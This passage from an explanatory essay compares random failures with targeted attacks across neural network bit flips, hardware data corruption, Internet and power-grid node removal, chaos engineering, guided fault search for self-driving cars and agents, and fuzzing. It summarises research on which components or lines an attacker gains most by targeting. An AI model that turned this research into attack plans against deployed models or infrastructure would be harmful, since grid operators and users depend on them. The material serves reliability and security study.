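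An attacker who knows only the model's design can tell which components these are. The team therefore compared flipping up to 64 random bits within the precise components with flipping up to 64 anywhere in the model. Each of the four language models fell to chance on MMLU in at least 81.5 percent of runs when the flips were in the precise components, and in at most 12.5 percent when they were anywhere. Results were similar for six image and speech classifiers, which fell to chance in at least 89.8 percent of runs with up to 32 flips in the precise components.

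This attack is partly random and partly optimized. The attacker has to select the components, but the bits within them are picked at random, like the random corners in the optical simulation. For the language models, knowing the right components makes the target at least 2,500 times smaller, which was enough to make collapse likely instead of occasional.

More exact knowledge can even be less useful. In real memory, an attacker can flip only certain cells, which differ from chip to chip. The team simulated memory in which only one bit in 100 million can be flipped and the attacker has one gibibyte of it to choose from. The attacker then has a 0.26 percent chance of being able to flip one particular bit and practically no chance of being able to flip a specific set of 28. An attacker who will accept any bit in the precise components has at least a 94.8 percent chance of being able to flip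 one. Under these conditions, the coarse attack reduced the six smaller classifiers to chance in up to 84 percent of runs, while three searches that relied on weight values never succeeded. The team did not run this comparison on language models.

Coarse knowledge of a network also stays useful for longer than a list of its most harmful bits, because retraining makes the list out of date but doesn't change which components use the precise format. Abumandour and colleagues kept training six classifiers while flipping up to four bits in each round. Four of them fell to chance accuracy in every run. Training repaired some of the damage to the other two between rounds, but their average accuracy still fell from about 95 percent to 16 and 25 percent.

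The value of information therefore depends on how precisely an attacker can act on it. An attacker with perfect control over memory would gain most from knowing the single worst bit, while one with poor control would gain more from knowing a large region where most flips do harm. An accidental fault that happened to concentrate its errors in the precise components could do similar damage.

The estimated danger from random errors also depends heavily on which parts of a system the errors can reach. Up to 12.5 percent of these runs collapsed after at most 64 random flips, while most of Liu and Chen's models survived hundreds of thousands or millions. The precise components can explain only a small part of the difference, because 64 random flips have at most a 2.5 percent chance of hitting them. Liu and Chen flipped bits only in the 8-bit weights of certain layers. They left out other parts,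 such as the scale factors, each of which affects many weights. Flips in those parts may account for much of the difference, though neither study tested this.

### Errors that hardware makes by itself

Hardware produces random errors even when nobody injects them. When a chip returns a wrong result without warning, engineers call it silent data corruption. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) cites reports that such errors caused 1.4 percent of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta was training Llama 3, and that they occurred every week or two while Google was training Gemini. (GPUs are the processors that do most of the calculation in AI training.) The 1.4 percent includes only errors that interrupted training, so it leaves out wrong results that nobody noticed.

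According to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a second-hand summary of Meta's research, about one device in a thousand now has a fault of this kind, compared with one in a million for errors caused by cosmic rays. If that is right, a cluster of 10,000 processors would contain about ten faulty ones.

These errors are random but less evenly scattered than the flips in the experiments. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most of them to hidden defects that appear only under certain conditions or after enough wear. A defective chip can then keep corrupting results for as long as it stays in use. *SDCs in the Wild*, a ByteDance study of 23 defective GPUs from a large training cluster, found that the errors depended strongly on the data and on which unit of the chip was doing the calculation. Standard stress tests missed more than 60 percent of the defective devices.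 Even a long test may never produce the inputs that trigger a fault, while an ordinary training job may produce them repeatedly.

An error during training also has a different effect from a flip in a finished model. It may disappear like ordinary rounding noise, or enter the weights and affect every later training step. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) injected faults into the training of small Llama-type models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused brief jumps in the loss that training minimizes, some produced invalid numbers, and some changed the weights permanently. As with stored weights, the effect depended on which bit was wrong.

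The harm done by defective hardware also seems to depend on the training run. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study, compared identical training runs on faulty and healthy machines and found that the harm was strongly related to how stable the training was, so the same defect can be harmless in one run and serious in another.

Training can recover from errors in a way a finished model can't, because the computer can repeat a suspicious step. Altenbernd and Wiesner found that recomputing the latest step whenever an update looked harmful largely removed the effect of the faults they had injected. But this requires detecting the error first. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 35 million GPU hours of training, reports that existing detection methods either slow training down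 too much or are not accurate enough, and proposes a system that checks for errors while training continues.

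## Random failures and targeted removals in networks

In a network such as a power grid or the Internet, losing one component also affects the others, because the routes through it disappear. Researchers describe these networks as *nodes* (such as substations or computers) joined by *links* (such as power lines or data cables). A node's *degree* is the number of links it has. The disturbance budget here is the number of nodes removed.

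The damage from removing nodes depends heavily on how evenly the links are spread. If links join pairs of nodes at random, most nodes have a degree close to the average, and very large degrees practically never occur. In other networks, new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links, so a few nodes become hubs while most keep only a handful of links. Such networks are called scale-free if the share of nodes with degree k falls as a power of k. In one pair of example networks, both with 130 nodes and 215 links, the five best-connected nodes link directly to 27 percent of all nodes in the network without hubs and to more than 60 percent in the network with hubs.

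### What happens when nodes disappear

That pair comes from Albert, Jeong and Barabási's *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000), which made the comparison famous. For the main experiment, they built one network of each kind, with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. They then removed nodes either at random or in order of degree, starting with the most connected. They measured the average path length, which is the average number of links on the shortest route between two nodes, and the share of nodes in the largest connected part.

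In the network without hubs, the average path grew steadily longer as nodes were removed, at about the same rate whether they were random nodes or the best-connected ones. In the network with hubs, removing a random 5 percent of the nodes left the path length unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5 percent doubled it. That network broke into small pieces after losing about 18 percent of its nodes, starting with the best-connected. When it lost 18 percent at random, 8,000 of the 8,200 remaining nodes were still connected to one another.

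The gap between random and targeted removals therefore came from the structure of the network. An attacker gains little by targeting the best-connected node if it has barely more connections than the others.

Albert and colleagues repeated the test on a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes. Each node was an autonomous system, a network run by a single operator such as an internet provider. Removing 2.5 percent of the nodes at random had no effect on path length, while removing the best-connected 2.5 percent, about 155 nodes, more than tripled it. Removing about 3 percent in this targeted way broke the map apart. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke apart when they removed the 6.7 percent with the most outgoing links, but it held together when they removed a large share of pages at random.

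### Whether the Internet map shows the Internet

Network engineers objected to the conclusion that the Internet has an Achilles' heel. *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009) points out that removing an autonomous system is unrealistic and may be impossible. A large operator's network is spread over many places, so no single act of sabotage would remove it. The links between systems are also commercial relationships, so two systems joined by a chain of links may still be unable to exchange traffic if the operators in between have not agreed to carry it.

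John Doyle and colleagues argued in 2005 that the real Internet's hubs are not at its core. If so, losing a hub would cut off the users attached to it but would not affect most other traffic. *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs*, a paper from the same group, adds that maps of autonomous systems leave out how the Internet's routing system detects and reacts to broken connections. Any serious study of an attack would have to include that reaction.

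These objections don't affect the results for the model networks, but they mean that the 3 percent figure describes a map of the Internet rather than the Internet itself. The right measure of damage is also unclear. *Graph Metrics for Internet Robustness* (2021), a survey, concludes that robustness depends on the service the network has to deliver and usually takes several measures to assess. For example, a longer path may ruin a video call without harming email.

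### The threshold for random failures

Cohen, Erez and colleagues (2000), in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, worked out how many random failures a network can take before no large connected part remains. Their argument starts with the node at the end of a randomly chosen link. Such a node has more links than average, because a node with many links is at the end of many. If ⟨k⟩ is the mean degree and ⟨k²⟩ the mean squared degree, the node's expected degree is

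κ = ⟨k²⟩ / ⟨k⟩

One of its links is the one that led there, which leaves κ − 1 leading onward. If a random fraction f of all nodes has failed, each onward link reaches a working node with probability 1 − f. Each step therefore reaches (κ − 1)(1 − f) new working nodes on average. If this number is above 1, the connected part keeps growing, and if it is below 1, the part soon ends. Setting it equal to 1 gives the threshold

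f_c = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

The formula assumes that the links are random apart from the degrees, and that closed loops are rare enough to ignore.

Suppose a network without hubs has 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links placed at random, so its mean degree is 4. For random links, the mean squared degree is 4² + 4 = 20, so κ is 20/4 = 5 and the threshold is 1 − 1/(5 − 1), or 75 percent.

A network with the same numbers of nodes and links could instead have 9,900 nodes with 2 links each and 100 hubs with 202 each. The mean degree is still 4, but the mean squared degree is 412, so κ is 103. The threshold is 1 − 1/102, or about 99 percent.

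The calculation for targeted removal is similar. Cohen, Erez and colleagues note in a second paper, *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* (2001), that removing the best-connected nodes lowers κ, because the largest degrees are gone, and also cuts the remaining nodes' links to the removed ones. In the example, the nodes left after removing the 100 hubs had only 2 links each to begin with, and just over half of all link ends belonged to hubs. Each step then reaches 1 × 0.495 new nodes on average, so the network falls apart. Removing 100 nodes at random would have taken out one hub on average.

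| Network with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links | κ | Random removal breaks it at | Removal by degree breaks it at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every node has 4 links | 4 | 67% | 67% | 1 |
| Links placed at random | 5 | 75% | 36% | 2 |
| 100 hubs with 202 links, the rest with 2 | 103 | 99% | 1% | 99 |

The last column shows how much the attacker gains from knowing the degrees. If all degrees are equal, this knowledge doesn't help at the start, though an attacker who recounts the links after every removal could still do better than chance. Removing nodes by degree is only a rule of thumb. A set of nodes chosen for its combined effect might break a network sooner, so the true worst-case figures may be lower than those in the fourth column.

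The finding that random and targeted removals do about the same damage in a network without hubs holds for path length while few nodes are missing. But as the middle row shows, a targeted attack needs only about half as many removals to break the network up. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review by Albert and Barabási, also says that targeted removal fragments networks with and without hubs sooner than random removal does. The original paper gave a single breaking point of 28 percent for the network without hubs. That is far below the 75 percent the formula gives for random removal, but it would be plausible for an attacker who recounts the links as the attack proceeds.

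Random failures can do a lot of damage to a network even if its threshold is high. The threshold marks the point where the last large connected part disappears, and that part may have shrunk a lot by then. If half the nodes in the example with hubs fail at random, only about 56 percent of the remaining nodes are still connected in one large part. In the network with randomly placed links, the figure is 80 percent, although that network has a lower threshold.

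In a scale-free network, the threshold depends on how quickly large degrees become rare. If the share of nodes with degree k falls faster than 1/k³, κ stays finite and there is a definite threshold. If it falls more slowly, κ grows without limit as the network grows, and the threshold for random failures approaches 100 percent. Cohen and colleagues took the exponent for the Internet to be about 2.5. With a million nodes, κ is then roughly 100, which puts the threshold at about 99 percent. With the same exponent, the equation in their second paper puts the threshold for targeted removal at about 5.6 percent, which means removing every node with seven or more links. Routes become much longer as the network nears that threshold, so communication would suffer before the network broke up.

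### Failures that spread through overload

The damage described so far is limited to the connections that ran through a removed node. In many networks, though, the node's traffic moves elsewhere and may overload other nodes. Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, argue that this makes attacks much more dangerous than one would expect from the connections alone. The connections themselves can hold up well even under attack. Motter and Lai cite a study in which the web stayed well connected after the removal of every page with five or more links, though this is hard to reconcile with the 6.7 percent breaking point in the earlier sample.

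In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of shortest paths that pass through it, and its capacity is a fixed percentage above its normal load. When a node disappears, traffic shifts to new shortest paths. Any node now carrying more than its capacity fails too, which shifts the traffic again, and this repeats until no node is overloaded.

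Motter and Lai removed one node at a time. In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with 20 percent spare capacity, removing one of the most heavily loaded nodes shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 others. Even when every node could carry twice its normal load, the largest connected part shrank by more than 20 percent. A randomly chosen node usually carried little traffic, and removing it did hardly any damage on average.

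The gap between random and targeted removals disappeared again in a network without hubs. When every node had exactly three links, neither kind of removal started a cascade, even with only 5 percent spare capacity. In a scale-free network with about as many links and the same spare capacity, removing one key node reduced the network to less than a tenth of its size.

The nodes in the power grid of the western United States have fairly similar numbers of links, so counting links reveals no obvious target, but their loads are very uneven. Removing one of the most heavily loaded of the 4,941 nodes cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even when each node could carry twice its normal load. Removing a random node or one of those with the most links started no large cascade.

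But Motter and Lai averaged over only 50 random removals on this grid, so their test could easily have missed a rare large cascade. If five of the 4,941 nodes could start one, 50 random removals would miss all five 95 percent of the time. A thousand separate random failures would have about a 64 percent chance of hitting at least one of the five.

### Attacking a grid with the wrong map

Electricity divides among all available routes according to their electrical properties rather than taking the shortest path. When a substation fails, its power may therefore shift to lines several steps away while a direct neighbour ends up carrying nothing. For this reason, Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, compared maps of connections with a model that calculates power flows, using data on 40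 areas of the eastern North American grid with 336 to 1,473 nodes each. In the power-flow model, a line shuts off if its current stays at least 50 percent above its rated limit for five seconds, and the power then redistributes.

They removed up to ten nodes, chosen in five ways, from each area and calculated how much electricity demand would go unmet. Removing ten random nodes caused an average blackout of 20 percent. Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power raised this to 72 percent, 3.6 times as much. The gap is much smaller than in the example with 100 hubs, mainly because random failures did much more damage. Ten nodes were about 1.4 percent of an average area, and losing that share at random would barely affect the model networks of Albert and colleagues.

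Lost connections to generators were a poor predictor of the size of any particular blackout. Hines and colleagues calculated how many generators each node could still reach after the removals, and compared the loss with the size of the blackout in the power-flow model. The correlation was 0.477 over all simulations and only 0.21 for random failures. Many removals that cut off less than 10 percent of these connections caused very large blackouts. The most dangerous attack also depended on the measure of damage. Removing the nodes that lie on the largest number of shortest paths was worst for path length, removing those with the most links was worst for lost connections, and removing those carrying the most power was worst for blackout size.

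An attack optimized for the wrong measure can do less damage than random failures. Wang and Rong had claimed that attacks on lightly loaded nodes could cause disproportionately large failures. To check this, Hines and colleagues removed the ten nodes that carried the least power. The average blackout was 5 percent, a quarter of what random removals caused. The two teams defined load differently, so this result doesn't fully refute the claim.

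Removing nodes by their number of links or their position on shortest paths also caused larger blackouts than random removal, although neither measure uses information about power flows. Motter and Lai, by contrast, found that the number of links was useless for choosing targets in the western grid. But they removed one node instead of ten, and their model did not follow the physics of electricity.

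### Small sets of vulnerable lines

Power lines can also fail without anyone targeting them. Yang, Nishikawa and Motter (2017), in *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids*, simulated such failures in the power grid of the United States and southern Canada, which has more than 100,000 transmission lines. They used 46 snapshots of the grid from between 2008 and 2013, covering different seasons and demand conditions. In each simulation, they shut off three random lines and let the power redistribute. Lines that overheated then failed one after another in a cascade.

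Very few lines overheated. The team called a line vulnerable if its chance of failing in this way was reliably above 1 in 2,000 per simulated event. In Texas, an average of 48 out of 7,637 lines were vulnerable under a given set of conditions, or 0.6 percent. In the western grid, the average was 81 out of 20,397, or 0.4 percent. Lines on dead-end branches almost never overheated, because power rerouted from elsewhere can't flow through them.

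Three random outages in Texas have about a 1.9 percent chance of including at least one of the 48 vulnerable lines. In the western grid, the chance is 1.2 percent. These figures are not the probability of a large blackout, because the vulnerable lines are those that fail during a cascade, and the outages that start it can be elsewhere. Yang and colleagues found that blackouts of 300 megawatts or more tended to start closer to the vulnerable lines than smaller ones did, so random outages can be dangerous without hitting any of them. The study did not test deliberately chosen outages, so it doesn't show how much an attacker would gain by choosing them.

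The three initial outages were also closer together in the network in large blackouts than in smaller ones. This suggests that three neighbouring lines brought down by the same storm are more dangerous than three unrelated faults. *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), by the same three researchers, shows that lines also tend to fail together later in a cascade, in groups that are often surprisingly large.

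The same three outages can cause a large cascade under some conditions and no damage under others. Average cascade size varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between snapshots of the grid, and few lines were vulnerable in all of them. A list of weak points therefore goes out of date as demand changes, but it remains partly useful because some lines are vulnerable repeatedly. In Texas, 2.9 times as many lines were vulnerable in at least two snapshots as would be expected if the vulnerable lines were distributed independently in each one. In the western grid, the factor was 5.9. Attackers would also have trouble compiling such a list because the detailed grid data are confidential, and Yang and colleagues got them under a non-disclosure agreement.

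Grid operators have the data and can also learn from ordinary accidents. Because the same few lines overheat repeatedly, Yang and colleagues suggest upgrading lines that overheated in past cascades. Operators would have to distinguish these from lines that only lost power because others failed, which were nearly four times as common in the simulations. Even then, adding capacity to the vulnerable lines could shift the problem to lines that had been safe.

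## Random testing and guided search for faults and software flaws

Engineers can look for a system's weak points before an accident or attack exposes them. They can cause faults at random and see what breaks. They can also use knowledge of the system to choose faults that seem likely to do damage, which makes the chosen faults optimized actions.

### Why random tests find shallow weaknesses

A large website runs on many small programs, called services, that depend on one another. In *Monkeys in Lab Coats*, a talk about testing at Netflix, Alvaro and Andrus consider a computation that involves 100 services. Testing the failure of each service separately takes 100 experiments. But there are about 3.9 million ways for four services to fail together, about 16 billion ways for seven, and 2^100 (about 10^30) combinations in all.

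Suppose that only one combination brings the site down, and that each test disables a random combination of the same size.

| Services that must fail together | Possible combinations | Random tests for a 95% chance of finding the fatal one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 4,950 | 15,000 |
| 4 | 3.9 million | 12 million |
| 7 | 16 billion | 48 billion |

At one test a minute, finding the fatal group of four would take about 22 years. Disabling more services at once doesn't help much. If half of the 100 services fail at random, the chance that they include a particular four is 5.9 percent. But almost any site would go down with half its services missing, so the test would provide no evidence about those four. Random testing does better if there are many fatal combinations. With a thousand fatal groups of four, 12,000 tests would probably find one.

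Netflix's random testing tool, Chaos Monkey, shuts down randomly selected virtual machines while they are serving customers. It runs only during working hours so that engineers can respond quickly. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), by members of the company's Traffic and Chaos Team, calls the tool a success and reports that all Netflix engineers now design their services to survive the loss of a single machine. That left Chaos Monkey with fewer weaknesses to find. In *What I have learned doing chaos at Netfix*, Hochstein (2018) recalls that it had already exposed the single-machine weaknesses when he arrived, and that the failures Netflix injected with its next tool were "scoped, not random".

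### Working backwards from a success

People who know a service well can suggest damaging combinations of faults that random testing would rarely produce, but every service then needs its own expert. In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon give the example of Jepsen, a framework for testing databases. In principle anyone can use it, but as far as they knew, its inventor had found every flaw reported with it.

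*Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale* (Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues, 2016) describes how Netflix automated the choice of which faults to inject, using a method called lineage-driven fault injection. The method starts from a successful request and traces everything that contributed to its success, which is its lineage. It then calculates which faults would have blocked every route to that result.

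In an example from the talk by Alvaro and Andrus, a system has to store data safely. The client broadcasts the data twice, and two machines, A and B, can each keep a copy. The data is safe if either broadcast reaches either machine, so there are four possible routes. There are six possible pairs of faults among these four components, and only two of them, losing both machines and losing both broadcasts, block every route. Losing machine A and the first broadcast does no harm, because the second broadcast can still reach machine B. A tester that picked pairs at random would waste two thirds of its tests on pairs that cannot cause a failure.

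Netflix's records of successful requests listed only the services that took part, not the backups, so the tool had to find the backups through testing. In one test, it disabled a store of ready-made film lists for the opening screen. The request still succeeded, because other services compiled the list from scratch. From then on, whenever the tool disabled that store, it also disabled part of its backup. Each test therefore either exposed a flaw or ruled out many later tests.

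The team applied the method to the request that starts the Netflix application, which involves about 100 services. Just under 200 experiments covered all the combinations that the method flagged as dangerous. They revealed 11 new critical failures that could stop customers from watching anything, and several of these failures required a combination of faults.

Comparing 200 experiments with 2^100 combinations exaggerates the advantage, however, because a random tester only has to hit one combination that fails. If only several of the 11 failures needed a combination, the others were presumably single faults, which random testing could have found in a few hundred tries. Alvaro and colleagues call their results preliminary, and they did not run random injection on the same request. But they report that an earlier prototype, which tested smaller programs in simulation, needed orders of magnitude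 fewer runs than random injection.

Netflix later built another guided tool, Monocle, which identifies dependencies between services and generates experiments from them. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019) compares the early random tools to vandalism and Monocle to "intelligent probing".

### Choosing the moment of a fault

In a moving vehicle, the damage from a fault depends on when it happens as well as where. A burst of acceleration may be harmless on an empty road but deadly when a pedestrian has just stepped out. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues built DriveFI, a tool that searches for dangerous combinations of fault and moment in simulated self-driving cars (*ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2019).

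The guided search used three simulated city drives with Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. Each drive had 2,400 scenes, or camera frames, and the team defined 41 types of fault. Each type sets one of the software's outputs to a wrong value for a single scene, such as full throttle or an obstacle that disappears. That makes 98,400 possible faults per drive. At nine minutes per simulation, trying every fault on all three drives would take about five years.

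DriveFI avoids most of these simulations by predicting their results. It uses a safety margin:

safety margin = distance the car can travel without a collision − distance it needs to stop

The first distance also accounts for the edges of the lane. A fault is critical if it reduces a positive margin to zero or below. To predict the margin, the team trained a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables influence one another, on simulated drives with and without random faults. The network estimates how a fault in one scene would change the car's speed, position and direction in the next, and equations of motion then give the new stopping distance. DriveFI goes scene by scene through a recording of a fault-free drive, makes this calculation for every type of fault, and keeps the critical ones. The guided search therefore depended on random testing for some of its training data.

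DriveFI selected 561 faults in less than four hours. Running them all in the simulator took about 54 more hours, and 460 of them (82 percent) were hazardous, meaning the car came within a metre of an obstacle or left its lane. About 95 percent of the hazards were accidents involving a pedestrian. The hazardous faults occurred in only 68 of the 7,200 scenes. These included the scene in which the software first registered a pedestrian, when the fault made the pedestrian disappear, and the scene in which the car began to brake, when the fault made it accelerate. On one of the three drives, no other vehicle was in the car's lane, and the search found no critical faults.

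By contrast, 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazards. In 2,400 experiments that flipped bits in the graphics processor, only 1.9 percent of the flips changed the commands to the throttle, brakes or steering. The software recovered each time. It recalculates its commands several times a second and smooths out sudden changes, so one wrong value rarely has time to matter. The car also has a wide safety margin at most moments of a drive. Another 7.35 percent of the flips made the software crash or freeze, which Jha and colleagues expect a car's backup systems to handle.

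But the random and guided tests did not draw on the same faults. About one in 640 faults on the full list for the three drives is among the 460 known hazards. In 5,000 random picks from that list, about eight would be hazardous, and the chance of finding none would be about one in 2,400. The random campaign must therefore have consisted largely of milder faults or safer situations. The bit flips, for instance, were in a different driving system, made by NVIDIA, on motorway drives. A fairer estimate of the search's gain compares its 82 percent success rate with the one in 640 for random picks from the same list, a factor of about 530. The factor would be smaller if DriveFI missed some hazardous faults.

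Longer-lasting faults caused some hazards without any guided search. When the team repeated a fault for 10 to 100 consecutive scenes, a few runs ended dangerously. In one, the car went to full throttle for about four seconds when it no longer had enough time to stop. A defective chip that keeps corrupting results may be closer to these repeated faults than to a single bit flip.

### Rare failures of trained agents

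Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much sooner a guided search finds failures that could also happen by chance. They tested AI agents trained either to drive a simulated car around a track or to keep a simulated human body standing. The search could choose only the starting conditions, such as the shape of the track or the posture of the body, and only from those that a random test might also have drawn, which makes the comparison unusually fair.

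At first there was little data to guide the search, because the agents almost never failed. A typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 attempts. The team therefore used records from earlier in training, when the agents failed much more often, and trained a neural network on them to predict which starting conditions were risky. For each test, the search drew a set of random starting conditions and ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk.

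| Task | Random attempts per failure, median (range) | Guided attempts per failure, median (range) | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 5 (3–11) | 198 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) | 33 (19–56) | 3,100 |

Guided search had a larger advantage over random testing on the task where failures were rarer. The advantage was smaller in computing time because the network needed training. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure, while guided search took 6 minutes plus 70 minutes of training, so it was about 61 times as fast.

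A simpler method was to repeat the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. It took about 10,000 attempts to find a failure in the median humanoid case, and it found none for one of the five agents, which had learned to handle the situations in which it used to fall but still fell in others. A list of past accidents can therefore miss the weak points that remain. The neural network is similarly limited because it can recognise only failures that resemble those of earlier versions.

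### Random characters that crash programs

Engineers had already used random tests on network protocols and processor caches when a storm prompted a study of everyday programs, *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989). One of the three researchers was connected to his workstation over a telephone line, and the rain put stray characters on the line that crashed several standard programs. The team then wrote fuzz, a program that produces random characters, and used it on 88 utilities, including editors, compilers and mail programs. On the six systems they tested thoroughly, between 24.5 and 33.3 percent of the utilities crashed or stopped responding.

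Random input exposed so many flaws that someone trying to crash these programs would have needed hardly any skill. Some of the flaws also mattered for security. Miller and colleagues traced one to the same programming practice that had created a security hole used by the Internet worm, which spread between computers in 1988. Noise on a telephone line could thus trigger the same kind of mistake that an attacker could exploit deliberately.

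The researchers published their tools and suggested corrections. When they repeated the tests in 1995, the results were better, "but just not enough better", according to *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, a chapter of teaching material about the studies. A later study, *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing*, reported that the tests crashed only 7 percent of 135 command-line utilities on Mac OS X, but that only eight of 30 programs with graphical interfaces survived. A low failure rate in one kind of program evidently doesn't carry over to another kind on the same computer.

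### Keeping the inputs that reach new code

Purely random data rarely gets far into a program that checks its input first. Suppose a program processes a file only if its first four bytes have particular values. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random file passes this check about once in 256^4 (4.3 billion) tries. Random testing is therefore very unlikely to reach any flaw in the code that runs after the check.

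This kind of testing is called fuzzing. Modern fuzzers get past such checks by keeping useful inputs. The fuzzer tracks which parts of the program each input runs, saves any input that reaches new code, and makes further random changes to it. If the program in the example checks the four bytes one at a time, each correct byte leads to new code. A fuzzer that randomly changes one of the four bytes at each step would need about 4,000 tries to get all of them right, a million times fewer than blind guessing. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains that this feedback lets the fuzzer gradually reach deeper into the code.

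The inputs such a fuzzer saves are optimized actions, but they are optimized for program coverage rather than harm. They can still help find flaws, because some flaws are in code that earlier inputs did not reach.

Fuzzing works on a large scale. Böhme and Falk (2020) report that Google had used more than 25,000 machines for continuous fuzzing since December 2016 and had found about 16,000 flaws in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in more than 160 open-source projects.

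However, further flaws become much harder to find. Böhme and Falk analysed runs of two widely used fuzzers, AFL and LibFuzzer, on almost 300 programs, totalling more than four years of processor time. Twice as many machines can find the same flaws in half the time, but each additional flaw found in the same time multiplies the number of machines required.

Each additional flaw is harder to find because the easy ones run out first. If a program has one flaw that a fuzzer hits once in a thousand inputs, one that it hits once in 10,000, one that it hits once in 100,000, and so on, each flaw takes about ten times as many inputs as the last. In Böhme and Falk's hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines and finds five more in a month by using 2.5 million. If each flaw multiplies the number of machines needed by the same factor, that factor is about 2.5. After Google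 fixes those five, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find at most another five in a month.

Böhme and Falk simulated additional machines by recording ordinary runs and compressing the time scale, assuming that twice as many machines would generate inputs twice as fast. Real machines would lose some time coordinating with one another, so more of them would be needed than the simulation suggests. For most programs, the number of new discoveries grew almost exactly with the logarithm of the number of machines, from one to a few hundred simulated machines. The hypothetical example, with millions of machines, is far outside that range.

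This protects the defender only against attackers who search in the same way. A different method may easily find a flaw that a fuzzer would hit once in a trillion inputs. For example, Böhme and Cadar describe tools that analyse the program and calculate which inputs would lead down each path. Such a tool could read the four required bytes from the check instead of guessing them. An AI model that looks for flaws by reading source code doesn't depend on random changes either, so Böhme and Falk's measurements don't show how quickly the resources it needs would grow.

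### When a random test finds nothing

When a random test finds no failures, accidents may rarely matter in that system, or the test may have been too short. Which is right depends on how often the system will face the same conditions in use. Uesato and colleagues note that ruling out a failure rate above ε takes at least 1/ε random trials. By the formula for repeated independent trials, 95 percent confidence requires about 3/ε. So after N trials without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/N.

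A humanoid agent that falls once in 110,000 attempts has about a 76 percent chance of completing a random test of 30,000 attempts without a fall. If one robot makes 100 attempts a day, it falls about once in three years, and its owner may reasonably consider it reliable. In a fleet of 10,000 such robots, about nine fall every day. The same clean test can therefore reassure the owner of one robot but not the operator of the fleet.

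The 5,000 random injections in the self-driving study caused no hazards, but by a similar calculation, the chance of a hazard per fault could still be as high as 3 in 5,000, or 0.06 percent. At that rate, a car that suffers one such fault a year would have about one hazard in 1,700 years, and a million such cars would have about 600 hazards a year. This upper limit applies only if the faults and driving situations on real roads resemble those in the test. The hazards that DriveFI found amount to 0.16 percent of the faults on its list, well above the limit, because that list contained more dangerous faults.

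When a failure requires several faults at once, a random test that finds no failure is often good evidence that accidents are unlikely to cause one, even in a large system, provided that the faults are independent. If four services are each unavailable 0.1 percent of the time, all four are down together for only about 0.03 milliseconds a year. A random test would almost certainly miss this combination, but the combination is also very unlikely to occur by chance in ordinary use.

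Guided search can also help estimate how often accidents will happen, if the tester corrects for favoring risky cases. Uesato and colleagues did this by testing risky starting conditions more often than they would come up at random and giving each resulting failure correspondingly less weight. To estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95 percent confidence, they needed 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000. For the driving agent, they needed 750 instead of 11,000.

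Uesato and colleagues also used this method to choose between 50 versions of the humanoid agent. In the random tests, 36 versions never failed, so those tests could not distinguish between them. The weighted search identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select. If the predictor overlooks some kind of failure, though, the estimated failure rate will often be too low. They therefore suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, and using the estimate from the random tests whenever these find at least several failures. At worst, this takes twice as much testing as random testing alone.

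## Accidental errors that cluster at the same weak points

Components that fail independently rarely fail at the same time. In a common-cause failure, however, several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason, as both cables in Köpenick did when the drill hit them.

### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often estimate this risk with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction β (beta) of each unit's failures has a cause that disables all the units at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. If two units each fail with probability p, the probability that both fail is about

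βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here βp is the chance of a shared failure, and the rest is the chance of two separate ones. The results below assume p is one in a thousand.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Two units both fail | Three units all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1% | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 10,000 |

With a β of 10 percent, two units fail together about a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A third unit barely helps, because the shared cause disables it too. Making each unit ten times as reliable reduces joint failures only about tenfold, rather than the hundredfold expected if failures were independent.

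The model is only as accurate as its estimate of β, and the shared cause may be something nobody thought of. *Murphy Was an Optimist*, by Kevin Driscoll, the Honeywell engineer who compared Murphy with Satan, describes a military system with three redundant trays of electronics in one bullet-proof enclosure. A capacitor in one tray exploded, and sharp pieces of its casing pierced and disabled the other two trays.

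### Twenty-seven versions of one program

A backup copy of a program has the same flaws as the original. In N-version programming, separate teams therefore write their own programs from one specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs produce. The method works best if different programmers make their mistakes in different places.

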